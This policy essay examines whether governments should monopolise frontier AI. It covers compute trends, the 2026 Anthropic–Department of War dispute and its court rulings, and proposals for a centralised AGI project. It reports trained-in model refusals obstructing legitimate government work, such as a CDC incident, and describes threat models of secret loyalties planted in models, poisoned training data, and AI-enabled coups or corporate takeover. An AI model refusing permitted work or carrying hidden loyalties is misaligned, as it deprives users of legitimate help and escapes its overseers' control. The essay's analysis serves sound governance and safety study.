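| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 21,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | 1,400 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 1,900 |

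DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computation. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the computation, but this comparison exaggerates the trend, since GPT-5 did slightly better than Grok 4 with far less computation. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 using about an eleventh of the computation. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and distillation may have let the Chinese developers benefit from computation that other companies paid for.

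A cluster of 1,900 H100s draws less than three megawatts, so it would not stand out among ordinary data centres. With 750 chips, the limit in the November rule, a developer could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. To keep a given capability out of private hands, a government would have to lower its limit year after year, until it was policing universities and medium-sized companies.

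The leading companies use the same improvements in method with far more chips, so the frontier advances too. Klyman and Piliero thought in 2024 that governments could restrict who builds the most advanced models but would find it nearly impossible to stop finished ones from spreading. The evidence since then supports them. A government could monopolise the making of the newest models within its own borders, because few companies can do it and their data centres are easy to spot. Controlling chips can slow a foreign rival but probably can't stop one as large as China. Possession of older models is about as hard to monopolise as possession of PGP. On current estimates, a state monopoly over frontier AI would therefore give the government exclusive use of each new level of capability for some months, unless it could also slow the foreign developers who publish their weights.

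## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In early 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for anything the law allowed. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The dispute tests premise 4, the claim that the state is a safer holder of powerful AI than the alternatives, because each side thought the other should not have the final say over the excepted uses.

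### From a contract to an ultimatum

Neither side disputes most of the early facts, which Judge Rita Lin sets out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the department cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack enemy computers. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision.

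In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban, which Amodei explained in a public statement on 26 February that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes at length. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current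 models too unreliable to control them. Better models might therefore have removed his second objection.

Two days before the statement, Hegseth had met Amodei and given him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

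At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and others six months to phase it out. An hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The ban would have covered Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres Anthropic depends on. That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

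Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier, Michael had written in the memo that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known section lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. In 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators for covid patients.

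Hegseth's threat was unusual because the department already had the product and wanted better terms. Under the Act's main regulations, a company may turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or orders an item the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were regular terms and that a Claude trained for autonomous weapons was a product it did not make. The government could have replied that national defence required the wider terms. No court had to decide the question, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

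The Act would have let the government decide how the military used Claude while the company stayed in private hands. This is several steps short of ownership on the scale from liability to monopoly. Using the Act against an unwilling AI developer would still have been a large extension of a law that presidents have mostly used to get goods faster.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) had to challenge in separate courts. The older one, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that foreign suppliers might plant faults in military computers. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. He must first find that milder measures are not reasonably available and explain this to Congress. The section does not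 let him stop other agencies from using a company or tell contractors whom to trade with in their private business.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), also lets an agency exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts, but its definition of supply chain risk is wider. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the definition covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The difference in wording mattered because Anthropic was an American company that had stated its restrictions openly.

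| Power | What it allows | What the government must show | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Making a company accept defence orders and fill them first | The order is needed for national defence | Hegseth threatened to use it and chose the designation instead |
| Section 3252 | Excluding a supplier from sensitive military systems | An adversary might sabotage or subvert them | Judge Lin struck down the designation in August |
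| FASCSA | Excluding a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts | Any person might sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product | An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### What the courts decided

Lin suspended the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. The government had initially claimed that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. It withdrew that claim after Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence for this beyond the company's public criticism and its stubbornness in negotiations. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond.

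The department also did not follow its own rules, which required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with the company. Lin left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

The government did better in Washington, where the federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) refused in April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military supply while the United States was at war with Iran. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC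 v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a developer "manipulates" a model under the Act when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The department could therefore reasonably worry that Claude might fail to act in combat. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the government had little to prove. The court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and, because national security was at stake, read ambiguities in the law in his favour.

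The majority pointed to Claude's past refusals of requests from government users. The incident in Lin's record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. That incident is weak evidence about the special version for the military, though it shows that refusals trained into a model can obstruct legitimate work. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned that use. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

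Both rulings on supply-chain risk can be right because the statutes differ. The judges disagreed more directly about the government's motive. Lin thought it was making an example of a critic, while Katsas thought it had excluded a supplier that rejected an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, feared that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

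### The position in December 2026

The department can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but contractors may use Claude for everything else. Lin's ruling stops the agencies it covers from enforcing Trump's wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

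In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

The dispute has not ruined Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Michael told CNBC the next day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out work such as weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He said the department no longer used Claude for war activities, although the military had used it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

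Other parts of the government have wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War, reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview, the company's model for finding software flaws. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. Michael argues that Mythos is a separate matter because it is particularly good at finding and repairing flaws. He has a point, since a model can be safe enough for checking code but too unpredictable for a weapon. But if officials thought Anthropic might poison its models, it would be strange to use one to check the government's software.

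### The argument from the monopoly on force

In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, takes the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to set terms for the US military, the government would have had every reason to destroy it. If AI becomes as important, he says, Anthropic can either leave decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

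Thompson accepts that today's models do not rival the US military, so his argument depends on how AI develops. He calls it "much more basic and brutal" than an appeal to democracy, because it rests on what a state with an army will tolerate. He says he does not want Anthropic destroyed, but wants it to accept that the government makes the final decision. He also distrusts Amodei's judgement and would rather the US government held such power than a company executive.

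Even if Thompson is right about how states behave, that doesn't show they would be safe holders of AI. A government might crush a rival because doing so is wise, or only to protect its own power. Thompson doesn't want a state monopoly either. He favours open models and argues that the best defence against AI is more AI. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that no state will tolerate an independent source of power, unless governments worry less about power spread among millions of users than about power held by one company.

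Noah Smith goes further in Noahpinion. He argues from the state's monopoly on force that no government can leave so powerful a weapon with a company. In his view, if one company controlled an AI far more capable than any human, its chief executive would in effect rule the world. If several companies did, their chief executives would be warlords and elected governments would survive only in name. Smith is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes the Trump administration's methods, but he thinks Anthropic must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

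The phrase "monopoly on force" comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state in 1919 by its successful claim to a monopoly of the *legitimate* use of physical force. In his account, private people may use force only as far as the state allows. A country that licenses gun owners and armed guards therefore keeps this monopoly without owning every gun. Smith predicts only that states will try to seize control of frontier AI "in some way", which could include strict licensing. His argument supports public ownership only if a licensed company could become strong enough to ignore the government.

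Thompson quotes a more practical argument from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are vague, so somebody has to decide what they mean in each new situation. If they are in a supplier's contract, the supplier's executives, whom voters did not choose and cannot remove, gain a say over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, raises a similar worry about relying on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Both arguments are reasons for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms, but neither requires it to own the company.

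### Property, industry and surveillance

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, agrees with much of this. In an essay that Smith quotes at length, Ball says it does not sound right for a company to limit the military's use of technology. A supplier may warn of technical limits, but Anthropic's terms felt to him more like policy. He thinks the military should probably refuse such terms, and that it could have cancelled the contract and publicly explained why.

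Ball objects to the punishment. He argues that when the government threatened to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers and customers, it was telling every company to accept the government's terms or be put out of business. He regards this as an attack on the principle of private property and one sign of a longer decline of the American republic.

Later events weaken this conclusion but don't refute it. A court blocked the broadest threats, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion. But Anthropic told the court that the measures, if restored, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A smaller company might have given in before any judge considered the case, and after the Washington ruling the department still has a strong threat to use against the next company.

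The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who joined Ball in signing a brief in support of Anthropic, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed warfare along with everything else. Governments banned or restricted particular weapons that factories could make, but people did not conclude that the state should own industry as a whole. (Communist governments did take over most of it, for reasons that had little to do with the danger of weapons.)

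American history partly supports Patel. In 1942 the US government halted the production of civilian cars and turned the factories over to military work, but the car companies stayed private. The comparison fits the uses of AI better than its manufacture, because industry then consisted of thousands of companies, each with a small part of the nation's capacity, whereas a handful of developers make the frontier models. Smith fears that an AI company could become a rival to the army, which no car maker could have done.

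Patel also warns that AI will make mass surveillance cheap. He imagines a model looking at one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras in the United States. Each frame takes about 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, and a cheap model costs about 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera produces about 3.15 million frames a year:

100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $32 billion a year

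If the price fell tenfold each year, the same work would cost about $320 million two years later. This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the footage, much of which belongs to private owners who might refuse to hand it over. Even so, falling prices can remove a protection that was never written into law. Until now, a government would have needed an enormous number of people to watch everyone. Thompson shares this concern, but he wants Congress to pass new laws to address it.

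Patel also warns that governments could misuse safety regulation. If a law gives officials power over models that pose a "catastrophic risk" or a threat to national security, a future government could use those vague terms against a model only because it refuses to help with surveillance. The dispute gives him some evidence, since Hegseth applied a law against sabotage to a company that had disclosed its restrictions. This risk is a reason for precise definitions and for judges to examine the evidence, rather than for rejecting all safety law. The two supply-chain statutes show how much the wording can matter.

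### Whether accountability requires ownership

Voters already control most weapons without owning the factories. Lockheed Martin, which is owned by shareholders, builds the F-35 fighter, and elected leaders decide where it flies. If the public wanted to ban domestic surveillance with AI, Congress could ban every agency from using AI this way, whoever owned the model. Government ownership would not create such a law, and it would make the law easier for the government to break because no outside supplier would be involved.

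A "lawful" use standard is only as strict as the law and the people who interpret it. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The agency had relied on the same statute for years with the approval of a secret court, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute did not authorise the programme. The American rules on autonomous weapons are mostly department policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A future secretary could rewrite that policy. Anthropic's contract was a poor substitute for legislation, but the company was right that the law left gaps.

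Thompson and Luckey are right that a company executive is not accountable to the public for filling those gaps. That point is a weaker argument for letting the executive branch decide alone. The officials who demanded the clause are accountable to the president, and most voters will never learn how they use a classified system. Accountability requires courts and legislators with access to the facts. A state monopoly would need this oversight more than the present system does, because only the government would hold the models.

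That leaves Smith's extreme case, in which a company could defeat the police and the army. Such a company could ignore a law or a licence, so a government would have to act before any company became that powerful. But it could do so by inspecting data centres, limiting their size or keeping its own copy of the weights. If it took over the models instead, a small group of officials might gain the same power to ignore the law.

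### When a refusal becomes a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, but it did not have one in February because the department could turn to other suppliers. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, and that by 1 May the department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for classified systems. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

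The answer changes if only one company can supply the product. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to provide Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and Ukraine had no comparable service. The Pentagon responded the following year by signing its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine. If one AI developer got far ahead of the others, its terms could constrain the military in the same way. The government therefore has a good reason to keep several suppliers in business, which a state monopoly would rule out.

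The timing of a refusal also matters, because a refusal in battle could get people killed, while one during negotiations leaves months to find a replacement. Michael says Anthropic told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. If he is right, a commander could have needed an executive's permission to use a weapon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operations. The bans were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see whether they were broken.

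A refusal trained into the model is harder for a commander to override, which is why it concerned officials in Washington so much. The department can check for such refusals before it installs a model, and it already tests each new version of Claude. But testing cannot cover every situation, and a government laboratory would face the same problem with its own model.

Suppliers have no power to refuse if refusing destroys them. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes the model can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Declining to buy it would have given the department full control over its own operations while leaving the company free to object. Under a state monopoly there would be no supplier to object, so any resistance to surveillance or autonomous weapons would have to come from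 government employees and contractors, or from legislators and judges who might not know the programme existed.

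## Proposals for a single government AI project

The Department of War could replace Anthropic because other companies sold comparable models. Several proposals would bring the leading American developers together in one project under government direction, which would leave no other supplier of the most advanced models. Their supporters have future AI in mind. They call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it matches people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence if it far exceeds them.

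### What the proposals would set up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of a single government project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One of them, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to stay nominally private and to work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps in a joint venture. The leading developers would merge under official pressure, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. The government would keep the military uses for itself, and companies could develop civilian ones once the most dangerous period was over. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also argues there is no better option.

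In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its first recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved, calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The details look more like a large purchasing programme. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defence would give AI supplies a DX rating, which moves an order ahead of all others under the Defense Production Act. In the original Manhattan Project the army owned the factories and the product, but the commission did not say who would own the AI models or ask Congress to stop anyone else from building them.

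Political conditions may have made it easier to propose paying AI companies than taking control of them. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for beating China, but little interest in regulating the AI industry.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a more drastic option without saying whether it would be a good idea. The president might use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce chips to a government project, leaving private developers with too few to train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. If it does, the government could gain a monopoly on new frontier models without nationalising any company.

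| Proposal | Who would own the models | Who would work there | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Perhaps a joint venture, with the government in command | A few hundred researchers from the merged companies | The leading ones would join, and private civilian work would follow later |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | Not specified | Companies under government contract | Free to continue, but behind the project in the queue for supplies |
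| Scenario in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | The government would control the project directly | Technical teams answering to a board and the executive branch | Possibly unable to get enough chips |

Later proposals are more cautious or more limited. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's investigation, warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to link the computers and data of government laboratories so that scientists can use AI in their research. It does not merge AI companies or restrict their models. The August 2026 proposal in Schneier on Security to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic would not create a single project either.

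Another version would share the project among allies. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, considers having several governments build AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. One model is Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members. Following this precedent, Forethought treats AGI as commercial infrastructure under a US-led coalition, which is less ambitious than the Baruch Plan's worldwide authority. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

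### Protecting the weights

A country's lead in AI is of little use if spies can copy its models' weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect their weights from the most capable states without government help. A government project could vet its researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in sealed rooms built for classified material, and guard the data centres. It would also have one security system to defend instead of several.

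Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why the security gain might be smaller than it seems. A single project would be a more valuable target, so rivals would try harder to break in, and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more employees to bribe and more buildings to enter. The government could also provide or require the same protection for several companies without merging them.

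The US government's record of protecting secrets is mixed. Soviet spies stole the bomb design from Los Alamos, and in 2015 the US personnel office disclosed that hackers, widely believed to work for China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Forethought thinks a central project would do more to keep model weights from weaker states and criminals than from China, which has the skill to attack it and the strongest reason to try. That would still help, since criminals might use a stolen model to make weapons. But the project could not stop foreign developers from publishing models only months behind its own.

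### Racing and time for safety work

If the United States had only one project, no domestic rival could overtake it during a delay for safety tests. Forethought expects this to reduce racing, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might compete with one another, and regulation could also reduce racing between separate companies. A single project would also remove the incentives rivals have to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research to appear more responsible.

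The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might let a single project move faster and use part of its lead to make its models safer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best American company would reach AGI in 24 months and the best Chinese developer in 30. If pooling cut the American time to 18 months, the lead would grow from six months to twelve, and the project could spend six months on safety and still keep the original lead. If China responded by pooling its own chips and also saved six months, the lead would return to six months, and a three-month bureaucratic delay in the American project would reduce it to three.

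A lead also helps only if the people in charge are willing to slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests are ambiguous, while they are receiving intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions, though he is not confident that a government project would make them well. Forethought adds that if the government creates the project to beat China, a pause will be harder to defend politically.

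The Manhattan Project shows how a government project can outlast its original justification. It was justified by fear of a German bomb, but the work went on after the Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 for that reason, and almost nobody followed him.

Officials might also tolerate more danger than a company would. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a government could accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of its AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI.) They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at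 three in a million. The comparison is a little unfair because physicists could calculate that risk and nobody can yet calculate the risk from AI, though that is hardly a reason to accept a larger one.

### Talent and speed

A merger could slow the work even before any official chose to pause it. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that companies can change strategy much faster than the government can. The group's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Aschenbrenner's own account of the early bomb programme gives it some support. Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000, and an American committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was feasible. But once the government committed itself in December 1941, it had a working bomb in less than four years.

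A government AI project would need the people who now work for AI companies, and many might not join. Aschenbrenner expects staff to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. They would be giving up well-paid jobs that have far fewer restrictions.

Nationality is a more serious obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many have since become American citizens, but those who haven't would normally be ineligible for security clearances. Relaxing that rule would avoid excluding some of the best researchers, but it would undermine the project's main advantage over a company.

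The Manhattan Project employed foreign scientists despite the security risk, which both helped and harmed it. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942, while Italy and the United States were at war. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, was a German refugee with British citizenship.

People who mainly fear an AI catastrophe may welcome slower progress, but less so if foreign developers kept their pace, because the project would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

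### Why rivals might sabotage the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think a government project would fail for another reason. They imagine a compound in the American desert, filled with chips and visible to satellites, whose stated purpose is to build superintelligence first. If the Americans lost control of the superintelligence, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If they kept control, China would face a rival that could design weapons it couldn't counter. Since both outcomes threaten its survival, China would have a reason to stop the project before it finished.

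China could sabotage the project in several ways. Spies could find out how it worked, and an insider or a hacker could then corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed badly. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the engineers might never realise they had been attacked. If this failed, China could launch an open cyberattack on the cooling or power systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Burying them would also not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

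Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect governments that understand the standoff to stop seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

History supports only part of this prediction. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have sabotaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not, even though China had no bomb yet. Covert interference with an American project therefore seems much more likely than a missile strike.

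The argument also applies to private projects, because an American company close to superintelligence would give China much the same reason to act. A government project would probably alarm China sooner, because its military purpose would be explicit and a single site would hold most of the country's effort. Several companies with scattered data centres would be harder to disable all at once. Forethought also warns that China might blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

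### How AI could remove the need for consent

Forethought's main objection is that one project would concentrate power. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

AI could gradually remove this restraint. Governments would probably begin by giving AI systems routine work that they could do faster and more cheaply than people. As long as enough trained people remained, a mass refusal could still stop an unlawful order. Once AI could run the tax offices, the police and the weapons without people, a leader could dismiss everyone who objected and still govern. Strikes would also lose their force if automated industry supplied the government's income. The cheap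 surveillance that Patel describes would help such a leader find opponents before they could organise. A seizure of power would then need the cooperation of only the few people who controlled the AI systems' instructions.

Small plots are also easier to hide. Suppose, as an illustration, that each person a plot needs has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 raised to the number of people:

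| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody exposes it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 500 | Less than 1% |

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how a small group might gain such control. The head of a government or company could openly demand AI systems that obey them personally. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model might pass on to later models it helped build. A group with exclusive access to the best AI could also use it to plan a coup and develop weapons that nobody else could counter.

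A single project would make some of this easier. Fewer outside experts would have the skill and the motive to look for secret loyalties. With no competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. It would also work closely with the president, who already commands the armed forces.

The danger is still some way off. Before a government could do without soldiers, it would need reliable robots and drones as well as capable software, and it would have to hand over most of its work to machines. Developers could also train the systems to refuse unlawful orders. But whoever controls the training could later remove that refusal from every copy at once, which is not possible with human soldiers.

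Forethought concludes, mainly because of this risk, that one Western project would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. The judgement depends partly on how its researchers weigh the dangers. They estimate a less than 10% chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought this chance much higher, and believed a single project would reduce it, could reasonably accept a greater risk of a coup.

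### Whether companies would be safer

One reply is that a private company could seize power too. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. He would rather rely on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained the state for centuries, than on the arrangements AI companies invent for themselves. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

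*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how one company could pull so far ahead. The leading developers have been within a few months of one another. If AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. The police and the army might then need that company's AI to protect them from attacks by other AI, but it could secretly serve the company's chief executive. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons.

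Cotra doesn't think private ownership is safe. She considers keeping several companies level, but a close race would leave each less time to make its models safe. She is more interested in two legal duties. Companies would have to sell any model they used internally to anyone who wanted it, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The law would also require internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training, and an outside body would have to check compliance.

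Her rule on sales would prevent a company from hoarding its most powerful AI, but it conflicts with the aim of keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists. The law would need an exception for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a company might abuse that exception to keep a model to itself. Forethought suggests a narrower duty, under which the leading developer would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation (computation adjusted for improvements in method) of its best one. This would limit the developer's lead without giving every customer the newest model.

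Private concentration of power is a good reason to restrain companies while courts and the police still can, but it does not by itself justify replacing them with the state. A government project cannot be restrained from outside, even for a time, unless Congress and the courts keep enough power to stop it.

Aschenbrenner correctly says that nobody keeps a state's nuclear weapons in check by giving companies rival arsenals. But the institutions he trusts work through people, such as tax officials and the officers who might refuse to fire those weapons. A project that automated the government could weaken these institutions by replacing those people, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

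Forethought doubts some people's prediction that rising costs will centralise AI development whatever governments choose. If frontier AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can both make a profit, and competition law discourages mergers. The government can also get what it needs through contracts, as it does with aircraft makers.

### Safeguards inside a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how a government project could limit its own risks. Her most important proposal is that Congress give binding authority to a board of technical experts. The project could not train a more capable model or give an existing one wider permissions without the board's approval. Developers would have to present evidence that each stage was safe before starting it, and both senior managers and technical staff could call an emergency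 halt.

To give the board early warning, technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model's effective computation had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. AI companies have already set thresholds for growth in computation for their own tests. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI retested its models after a doubling, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one.

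She suggests modelling the system for urgent warnings on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in the late 1950s. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe so that the project's managers did not assess their own work, and internal auditors would check both. Employees could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve each objection rather than just record it.

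She would also have the project develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that its leaders could negotiate one if AGI proved too dangerous to build. This would leave them an alternative to racing, if they were willing to take it.

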